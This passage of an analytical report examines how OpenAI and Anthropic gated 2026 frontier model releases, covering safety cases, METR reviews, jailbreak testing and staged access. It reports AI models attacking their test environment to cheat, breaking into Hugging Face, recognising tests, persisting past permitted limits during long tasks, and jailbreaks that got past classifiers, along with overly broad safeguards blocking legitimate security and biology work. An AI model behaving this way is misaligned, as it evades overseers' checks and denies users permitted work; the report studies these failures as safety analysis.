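The framework gives no number for "sufficiently minimized". A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. In StageOpt, by contrast, the safety threshold h is fixed before the search starts, and the person who wants the result has no say in whether a setting passes.

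In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at the High level for cybersecurity. A watchdog group alleged that the release broke SB 53, a new California law that requires developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. According to Fortune (2026), a violation could cost OpenAI millions of dollars in fines, and the case could become the first test of the law. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. If courts hold companies to their published frameworks, companies will have a stronger reason to obey their gates, but also a reason to write them vaguely.

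### GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

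On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had this level of capability. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent, including in training. OpenAI took these steps without being sure that Astra was Critical, as Anthropic had done with its own uncertain cases.

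The company had another reason to tighten its controls on training. After other OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and software rewards its successes. In an interview quoted by the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the reason was that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that they pursued aims their developers did not intend.

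OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes what followed. On August 28, after meeting the new requirements, the company restarted the large run, which was for future versions of Astra, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. It formally designated Astra as Critical on September 1 and released it to the public on September 3, but limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. A programme called Daybreak Blue was to extend that access later to more people defending computer systems.

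| Date | Step | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Paused uses of Astra that lacked the new controls | Narrowed the envelope |
| August | Paused some training for two weeks | Delayed both widening and optimising |
| August 28 | Restarted a large training run | Widened and optimised together, inside OpenAI |
| September 1 | Designated Astra as Critical | Did neither, but raised the standard of evidence |
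| September 3 | Released Astra to the public | Widened access |
| From release | Let a few testers do advanced cyber work | Widened the permitted uses for a small group |
| Planned | Reduce false alarms from the safeguards | Mostly optimising |

The restart of training is the hardest step to classify. OpenAI did it to produce a better model, which is optimising, but could not do so without also producing an untested one, which is widening. Under the test given earlier, a change that does both needs the same evidence as widening, and the Critical rule in effect requires this.

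For Astra itself, OpenAI came close to widening the safe envelope before optimising usefulness. It delayed parts of development and release while it worked on safeguards, and it released the model with filters that it expected to be stricter than it ultimately wanted, so users could expect the model to refuse or interrupt some legitimate work at first. OpenAI planned to reduce these interruptions afterwards, which is the optimising stage. Across versions, however, it interleaved the two stages, because it was already training Astra's successors six days before it released Astra.

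The formal designation made little practical difference. OpenAI had already applied stricter controls for more than three weeks, and it released the model two days after the designation. OpenAI alone made the decisive judgement that the safeguards were good enough, although it had promised to involve government agencies and safety organisations in testing the model's capabilities.

### How strong the evidence for Astra was

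There was strong evidence that Astra was dangerous. It scored 100% on a test of writing exploits for known software flaws. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen the answers during training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it took control of a computer through a well-protected browser when the browser opened a single file.

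Evidence that the safeguards worked is harder to judge. In tests that used jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. The failure rate thus fell from 41% to 8.5%, or by almost four-fifths. But attackers can try more than once. If ten attempts had independent results, the chance that Astra would comply with at least one would be

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

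For Sol, it would be over 99%. Real attempts are not independent, since a jailbreak that fails once will often fail again and one that works can be reused. OpenAI also uses classifiers to check requests and replies, has staff investigate suspicious use, and makes the model refuse more from accounts it considers risky. The 91.5% figure covers only the model's own refusals, so it doesn't measure how often an attacker would get past all these protections together.

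A second test measured what the model does without a malicious user. OpenAI gave both models very hard or impossible hacking exercises and left a way to cheat by attacking the surrounding computer system. Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. If there were 100 tests, zero attempts would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. A larger worry is that a capable model may recognise such a trap and behave well only during the test.

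OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, adds a simulation using more than 54,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's staff had given its models. Monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often for Astra as for Sol. These tasks resemble ordinary use more closely than a trap does. The overview also discloses that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, which weakens any result that depends on reading that reasoning.

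These comparisons show that Astra behaves better than Sol, but the gate was supposed to establish that Astra was safe enough. A more capable model can do more damage each time it fails, so a lower failure rate doesn't necessarily mean a lower risk. For example, if Astra failed a fifth as often as Sol but each failure did ten times as much harm, the expected harm would double. OpenAI's evidence supports the claim that its safeguards improved a lot in a few weeks, but whether Astra meets the safety threshold is left to the company's judgement.

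### Safety cases

A safety case, such as the one Waymo prepares for its driverless cars, is a structured argument that sets out that judgement so that others can check it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. A safety case must explain why the test results imply safety and what would have to be true for the argument to fail, so a list of results is not enough.

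Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort arguments that an AI system is safe into four categories. A developer can argue that the system cannot cause a catastrophe, that strong controls would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers have judged it safe.

The staff assistant described at the start of this report shows how these arguments depend on the envelope. It has no tools and a person reads every reply, so the company can argue mainly that the model is unable to cause serious harm. If the company adds tools, that argument no longer holds and it needs one about controls, such as an isolated computer for running code and a monitor that can stop it. If the agent later works unsupervised for hours, the controls have to catch problems that nobody is watching for, and the company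 may also need to argue that the model is trustworthy. Each widening can require a new kind of argument, usually one that is harder to support.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* moved the idea from release to the earlier stage of training. It proposes requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any of their most advanced reinforcement learning runs. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted, which makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match.

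*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. The documentation has to cover how the training avoids teaching bad behaviour and how the company isolates the model and monitors the run. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which includes a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must reply, and the case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, each of whom can veto the run.

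The guidelines also cover what happens after approval. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. If somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company must start a plan to pause every affected run. These rules make stopping the default, as Anthropic's if-then rules did but its Risk Reports mostly don't. However, everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and the company was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

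### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* is one of the most detailed arguments of this kind. Its section on misalignment in high-stakes settings makes eight main claims, including that the models probably have no strong hidden capabilities, that the problems Anthropic knows about are unlikely to do much harm, and that severe, undetected misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely".

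Anthropic supports the last of these with four weaker claims that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", based on earlier models, experiments in which staff deliberately tried to train bad models, the particular training used, and tests on the finished models. Weak evidence can add up to a strong conclusion, but only if the pieces are independent. Suppose the initial chance of hidden misalignment is 10%, and three separate results are each three times as likely if the model is sound as if it is misaligned. The chance then falls to about 0.4%. But if all three results could have the same explanation, such as a model that recognises tests, they may count as only one, which would leave the chance at about 3.6%.

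In METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low as of July. But they thought it was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

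In Clymer and colleagues' terms, METR accepted the argument from inability and doubted the arguments from control and trustworthiness. This matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to widen, because an argument from inability holds only for the models it describes. It supports using those models within the present envelope but gives almost no support for using a stronger successor. The Risk Report lists among its limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. If they do, even a good record with earlier models would be weak evidence about the next one.

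Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review by Jurkovic and colleagues or removed passages from it. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, so the review is better evidence than those terms might suggest. But the reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their work as fairly lightweight, so they tested the report's reasoning more than its facts.

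A second METR review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), drew on much better access to Anthropic's private data. It again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for speeding up AI research. Informed people who looked at much of the same evidence could therefore disagree about whether a gate should have been triggered. This supports Anthropic's complaint about ambiguous thresholds and shows why a company should not be the only one to decide.

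### Competition and the height of the gate

A company that stops at a gate loses sales, and its rivals may catch up. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives one measure of the expense. It also reports that OpenAI's slowdown came days after Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Both companies were preparing to go public at the time.

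OpenAI's 2025 framework allows for this pressure. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The argument for this clause is that if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, one company's refusal prevents little harm, while customers lose a useful product from a more careful supplier. That is sound if the two models are equally capable and the rival's stays available. But the rival may fix its safeguards next month, or its model may be worse at the dangerous task. Attackers can also use both models. If every company adopted the clause, the least careful one would set the level that all the others had to beat, and a company could meet that standard while still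 falling far short of its original safety threshold.

Anthropic also cites competition in its case for version 3.0, but its strongest example is security against the best state hackers, which one company may be unable to achieve however much it spends. A commitment that nobody can keep will eventually lead to a halt or a broken promise. Anthropic changed the commitment before that happened and said so, but in doing so it gave up the chance to show whether it would have halted.

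Companies would find gates easier to respect if their rivals had to stop at the same ones. OpenAI made several such proposals in late 2026. In early September, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) argued on the company's behalf for mandatory national safety rules that depend on a model's capability. Later that month, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common international measurements and incident reports.

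The most specific proposal came on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and OpenAI itself. It suggests limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which would rise as confidence in safety grows. At each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before going further. The first check would be whether people can monitor the model well enough. OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground, and says its own pause in training and evaluating its most capable models set it back against competitors.

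The proposal would use several tests to tell when a model reaches a threshold, including perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gave each correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower figure. Perplexity is easy to measure and hard to dispute, which would help with the ambiguity that troubled Anthropic. But it covers only one axis of the envelope, since giving a model a web browser or letting it work unsupervised for a day can make it more dangerous without changing its perplexity.

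OpenAI has not specified the first threshold or the evidence a company would need to pass the monitoring check, so as it stands no company could fail it. In the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Canadian education researcher Downes (2026) dismisses the plan as an elaborate way of setting no limits. That is too harsh for a proposal offered as a starting point, since requiring safeguards before further progress would be a real limit if someone enforced it.

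### Whether voluntary gates hold

Critics of voluntary gates argue that companies will bend them once they become expensive. Evidence from inside OpenAI supports this. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned executives about weak security months before the attack on Hugging Face. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that a safety employee named Robinson, who objected to the company's habit of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems emerged, resigned.

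Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, thinks safety cases will fail in the same way. He argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Reviewers will therefore have to rely on judgement, and their conclusions will be confusing and open to dispute. There will also be heavy pressure to continue. He expects reviewers in that position to approve dangerous models, and companies to carry on as before with the reviewers' approval.

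He adds that a gate before deployment may come too late, like testing a car's brakes at the edge of a cliff. Someone could steal a dangerous model, or the methods for building it, while it was still waiting for approval. OpenAI's Critical rule and its training guidelines partly answer this objection, since they apply during development, but they don't address the objection about judgement. METR's reviews give that objection some support. METR found the evidence against misalignment inadequate, but had no agreed standard by which to fail Anthropic's report.

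The events of August 2026 count against the strongest version of the criticism. OpenAI stopped valuable training runs and delayed its best model when no law required it to. Anthropic built its level 3 safeguards because its own policy required it. But these delays lasted weeks, and Anthropic described the burden of level 3 as reasonable. The companies' record shows that they will accept a moderate burden, but Anthropic changed the rule when it expected the higher levels to be much more burdensome.

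A gate also depends on staff who are willing to say no. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had helped lead its work on safety cases. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny wrongdoing and say that their abrupt dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. They have an obvious interest in the dispute, but if they are right about their colleagues, that fear would weaken the dissenting reports and vetoes on which OpenAI's guidelines rely. They also urge the company to keep Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators the kind of continuing access that employees have.

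Outside reviewers with that access, and with the power to stop a run, would make a gate much harder to weaken. Westover would go further and use limits that need no judgement about a particular model, at least until a science of risk assessment exists. He suggests, for example, barring companies from using any model in AI research for six months after making it. A company would find it hard to dispute whether six months had passed, but the rule would delay a safe model for as long as a dangerous one.

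## The release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models, step by step

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, the first of its Mythos-class models, in April 2026. These models are unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing attacks that use them. The company gave the model only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend computer systems or maintain critical software. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a wider release. The company hoped to offer similar capabilities to all its users once it had built stronger safeguards.

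Project Glasswing widened the operating envelope slightly by giving access to users for whom the model's most dangerous ability was also its most useful. The skill that would let a criminal exploit a flaw to break into a hospital's network also lets the hospital's software supplier find that flaw first. By early June, Anthropic was expanding access to 150 organisations, according to the security news site CSO.

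Meanwhile, Anthropic worked on safeguards for the public. It already ran classifiers on its less capable models, where a missed request would do less harm, and it extended them to cover more topics. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the month before the public release, the company moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards. Some of them could have been improving products instead, so widening the safe operating envelope may have taken time away from optimising usefulness.

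### One model with different safeguards

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. Anthropic says they are the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards. It also planned a third arrangement for a small number of biologists.

| Users | Cybersecurity safeguards | Biology and chemistry safeguards |
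|---|---|---|
| The public (Fable 5) | On | On |
| Glasswing partners (Mythos 5) | Lifted | On |
| Selected biology researchers (planned) | On | Lifted |

Classifiers check users' requests to Fable 5. If a request appears to concern cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older model Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the system tells the user. The same happens with suspected distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model.

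The design resembles SOOPER, an algorithm in which a cautious policy takes over when a newer one might use up the safety budget. Here the cautious policy is Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had already released to the public. The company therefore only had to show that the classifiers would flag the right requests, not that the new model's answers to those requests would be safe. But SOOPER adds up the harm over a whole run, while a classifier can miss an attack spread over many conversations. Partly for this reason, Anthropic began storing all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* points out that this overrode earlier agreements to store nothing.

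### What the tests before release found

With the classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's offensive cybersecurity tasks, but those tests did not include attempts to evade the classifiers. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding faults, tested deliberate evasion. Anthropic reports that more than 1,000 hours of this testing produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that testers found a handful of more limited jailbreaks. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of tests.

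If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate, then finding none in 1,000 hours is consistent with a rate of up to about three per 1,000 hours, at 95% confidence. At that upper limit, 42 people working eight hours each would find about one a day. The bounty therefore supports a claim about how much work it takes to find a universal jailbreak. Anthropic made a similar claim. It thought that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch before anyone used them widely.

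Fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback, but the rate could have been much higher for the people the safeguards affected most. If 3% of sessions concerned security or biology and all of them fell back, the overall figure could still be below 5%. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 passed his routine work, including responding to break-ins and basic forensics, to Opus 4.8.

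### Accepting safeguards that were too broad

Anthropic expected such complaints. It said its priority was to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Its earlier biology classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to weapons, and Anthropic was no longer sure this was enough. It worried about well-funded groups doing dangerous research, and the models had become better at practical science. In one test, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task.

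Fable 5 therefore launched with almost all biology requests blocked. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Programmers rarely saw a fallback, so the delay would have been much worse for them than the broad classifier was. Biologists gained little from the release but also lost little. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the newsletter thezvi, points out that Opus 4.8 was still available on the same terms as before. The argument is weaker for security staff outside Glasswing, who had to keep using the older model while attackers looked for ways to jailbreak the new one.

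Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this band of requests a safety margin. The margin makes harmful requests less likely to get through. It also limits the damage from jailbreaks, because one that gets only slightly past the classifier reaches requests that were unlikely to do harm anyway.

### The suspension of June 12

Three days after the release, the US government applied export controls to both models. Anthropic had to stop foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using them. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

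According to Anthropic, the government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, had written code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The government was apparently concerned that foreign attackers could use hacking skills that the safeguards were supposed to withhold.

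Anthropic objected that the bypass had exposed nothing unique to its new model. Many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, including Opus 4.8, which answers flagged requests. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic considered the work routine defence within the safety margin, and complained that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 100 security leaders also asked the government to reverse the order. They argued that it deprived defenders of a tool while the Chinese company Zhipu AI filled the gap with its own model.

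Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that this bypass did little harm, but weaker evidence about what else the same method could have unlocked. Nobody could have known that on June 12, so a short pause to find out was defensible. An order based on nationality was a poor fit for the problem, though, because a jailbreak works for any user. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose cybersecurity safeguards Anthropic had lifted, so a way around those safeguards was no reason to think the model less safe for its vetted users.

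The bypass affected the envelope by weakening part of the evidence that Fable 5 was safe for the public, whereas the order removed permission to use both models in many conditions where the safety evidence was as good as before, such as a programmer in Canada fixing a web page.

On June 26, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 for some US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5, the less restricted model, returned first, probably because Anthropic already knew who its users were. Fable 5 had a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic says testers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

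Anthropic also promised to give government evaluators earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, so the evaluators could test both before a broad release. This gave an outside body a role in later decisions to widen the operating envelope, though the promise was voluntary and included no stated veto.

### How the safeguards narrowed

Anthropic first relaxed the safeguards on August 7, when it changed the biology classifier. It says it rewrote the rules the classifier learns from, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and research with both peaceful and harmful uses. The announcement gives the 85% fall in biology fallbacks but no figure for dangerous requests that the new classifier misses, so the published evidence measures the gain in usefulness much better than safety.

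The evidence for the next step was better. On September 1, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form of a program that people write and read. It is not allowed to search compiled programs, which are what outside attackers usually have. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) includes results from testing the underlying model without safeguards, and these support allowing searches for vulnerabilities while still blocking the model from writing exploits.

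| Test | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found a flaw in open-source software | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| Turned a known Firefox flaw into a working software exploit | 52.4% | 88.4% | 98.0% |

The new model was no better at finding flaws than Opus 5, which the public could already use to find them, but it was far better at turning flaws into attacks. Letting people use it to find flaws therefore gave attackers little they did not already have, whereas letting people use it to build attacks would have given them a lot. The decision also meant that Anthropic was openly permitting much the same behaviour that had led to the suspension less than three months earlier.

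Anthropic then tested how well the revised safeguards resisted attack. Fable 5.1 was about as resistant as Fable 5 to an automated attacker that had 400 attempts at each task and could go back and try another approach whenever the safeguards blocked it. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours on the model and found no universal jailbreak. By the earlier calculation, this rules out only a rate above one universal jailbreak per 25 hours of testing, so it is much weaker evidence than the bug bounty for Fable 5.

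In four of Trajectory Labs' sessions, testers obtained a working software exploit by combining harmless-looking material from Fable 5.1 with the dangerous steps from a weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do as well on their own. Even so, testing one model at a time may miss what an attacker can do using two together.

The system card also shows why a better model needs new tests in its old uses. Fable 5.1 was more useful than Fable 5, but without a system prompt or the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds in its products, it gave harmful help in response to 5.3% of harmful requests, compared with 3.1% for Fable 5. Anthropic's grading was deliberately strict, and the instructions it gives the models on its website brought both figures down to about 0.5%.

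Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that early testing found about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, including falls of 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If these reductions compound with the earlier ones, Fable 5.2 blocks roughly 84% fewer cybersecurity requests and 91% fewer biology requests than Fable 5 did in July. These totals are imprecise because Anthropic measured the changes on different products and kinds of request.

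Most biology research and tasks such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) still go to older models. The safeguards have therefore narrowed mostly by letting through more everyday questions and defensive coding.

Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1, but a change in the underlying model weakens one argument for the September relaxation. The argument is that a public model adds little risk if it is no better at finding flaws than an existing one. By November, Anthropic's model no longer clearly met that condition. In a test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. If Fable 5.2 may still search source code, Anthropic needs another reason to think this is safe, such as evidence that defenders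 benefit more than attackers.

Anthropic also relaxed the rule on storing data. In September, it announced a system that would store the data used for safety checks on customers' own servers. Until that system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 with no data storage. This made the models more attractive to companies with strict privacy rules, but it suspended a safeguard against attacks spread over many requests before the replacement was available. The change therefore widened the operating envelope as well as optimising usefulness.

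### Access for vetted users

Anthropic expanded trusted access, in which it checks who a user is and then lifts some restrictions, for people whose work the safeguards still blocked. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only some US organisations could use it, and Anthropic was discussing wider access with the government. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reports that the company had enrolled the first participants in a separate programme for biologists, which it was setting up with the government.

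The larger change for security teams came in October. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access, and teams apply for the one that fits their work. The programme had previously eased restrictions only on Opus and Sonnet models. It now included Mythos 5.1 and was to cover future models too. Covering future models is convenient for customers, but it commits Anthropic in principle to widening access to models that nobody has yet tested.

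With vetting, the risk depends more on who the user is than on what they request. A verified security company can get a working software exploit without a classifier assessing its intent, but so can a thief who steals one of the company's accounts. Anthropic reduced the risk of misuse by unvetted business customers by restricting what they can do with the model. They can use Mythos through Claude Security, a product that scans their code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review, but they can't give it any task they like.

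### Which steps widened the envelope

Nearly every step in the release involved some widening.

| Date (2026) | Step | Type |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview for selected defenders | Widening to a small group |
| June 9 | Fable 5 for the public, with fallback | Widening to all users, with risky topics excluded |
| June 9 | Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners | Both: a new model for existing users |
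| June 12 | Suspension of both models | Narrowing |
| June 26 to July 1 | Return, with a stricter classifier on Fable 5 | Widening back, with some loss of usefulness |
| August 7 | More precise biology classifier | Mostly optimising, with some new tasks |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1, with searches of source code allowed | Both |
| October 6 | Mythos 5.1 in the Cyber Verification Program | Widening to more vetted users |
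| November 9 | Fable 5.2, with fewer blocks | Both |

The clearest examples of optimising were price cuts, such as the one in November from $10 to $8 per million units of input text. Other improvements came with a new model or a changed safeguard, so Anthropic also had to gather safety evidence for them.

Anthropic widened access to all users quickly, before its safeguards were precise, by excluding the topics it was least sure about. It then made the product more useful by reducing those exclusions, so widening and optimising overlapped. Releasing early gave the public 59 more days with the model than waiting for the August biology classifier would have, or 40 after subtracting the suspension. The true gain may have been larger, since experience with real requests can help engineers reduce false alarms.

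Waiting might also have avoided the suspension. Amazon was a Glasswing partner, so its researchers might have found the bypass in a longer private test, and Anthropic could have fixed the classifier before the release. But a longer test would certainly have delayed the release, and it might not have prevented the suspension. The June tests had already run for more than 1,000 hours without uncovering a problem that Anthropic thought serious enough to justify a delay.

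The suspension also shows that a government can keep a company from using all of the operating envelope that the company's own evidence supports. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 at once because it and its cloud partners controlled the servers. But it could not verify users' nationality, so it had to withdraw the model from everyone, including Americans, who could otherwise have kept using it while the investigation continued. A company that expects governments to intervene therefore has a reason to build ways of restricting access by user, topic and tool before it releases a model widely.

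## Learning what is safe from limited, monitored use

The strongest practical argument for interleaving is that tests before release never fully match real use, so a company can get some of its safety evidence only by letting people use the system. For example, the bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension became known within three days of release, despite long testing beforehand.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives three reasons why tests before release can misrepresent how a model behaves in ordinary use. Testers mostly write tests for failures they have already thought of. They deliberately pick difficult or hostile requests, so the failure rate in a test is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use. Models can also often recognise a test, and may behave better in one. When OpenAI had GPT-5.2 sort conversations, the model labelled almost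 all the traditional test material as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the paper behind that post, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues checked how well OpenAI's usual tests had predicted what happened after release. These tests reuse prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common with a new model. The tests predicted the direction of the change correctly in seven of those cases, about as often as random guessing would.

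In practice, learning from use usually means doing some optimising along the way. A pilot produces evidence only while people use the system, and they will soon abandon a poor one. The company can also see from their conversations what needs improving. Strictly, though, the argument requires only that a company widen the envelope in steps and watch what happens at each one, so it could run a pilot with new customers and leave all improvements until later.

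### From GPT-2 to iterative deployment

In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2, which could write several coherent paragraphs, in stages. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, as Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. It published the smallest of four versions in February, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and progressively larger ones over the next nine months, ending with a version that had 1.5 billion.

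Between releases, OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse, and four outside organisations studied questions such as how extremists might use the model and whether software could detect its writing. Staff saw people discussing misuse, but those people seemed to lack the skill to carry it out. This was useful evidence about amateurs, but Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that state-sponsored groups were much harder to observe. OpenAI could not have withdrawn any version after publishing it. Other researchers were already building similar models, so withholding the largest one would have achieved less and less.

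OpenAI later adopted *iterative deployment*, which means releasing a system, learning from how people use it, and applying the lessons to the next one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* bases this on the view that AI advances through a series of increasingly useful systems, so developers can learn from each one about the next. It attributes the caution over GPT-2 to an older view that the danger would arrive all at once.

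Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later headed OpenAI's policy research, rejected this history. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports his reply that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared lessons at each one, which is what iterative deployment means. He was more worried about the burden of proof, because he thought the company was preparing to keep releasing models unless someone produced overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. StageOpt instead keeps a setting outside the safe set until there is evidence that it is safe. A company can learn from use under either rule, but only StageOpt's rule protects it when there is little evidence.

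Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each differs little from the one before. StageOpt relies on much the same assumption about neighbouring settings. OpenAI partly agrees, calling lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive for future ones.

### OpenAI's long-running model

The best-documented recent case is a model that OpenAI described in July 2026. The company had designed it to work alone for very long periods, and it had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. A limited number of staff used it under monitoring.

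While pursuing its tasks, the model sometimes acted outside its permitted limits. Earlier models had usually stopped at a restriction and gone back to the user, but this one often kept trying. Existing evaluations had missed this. Many of the usual safety controls check only one action at a time, which is not enough for a model that works for hours or days, because each step can look acceptable even though the whole sequence leads to something the user would never have approved.

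OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations and trained the model to remember instructions better, because it had found that its models became worse at remembering them during long tasks. It also gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing, and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user.

To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. OpenAI deliberately made the safeguards cautious at first and has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions. It thus widened the envelope to a few staff, narrowed it, and widened it again with better safeguards before optimising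 those safeguards for convenience.

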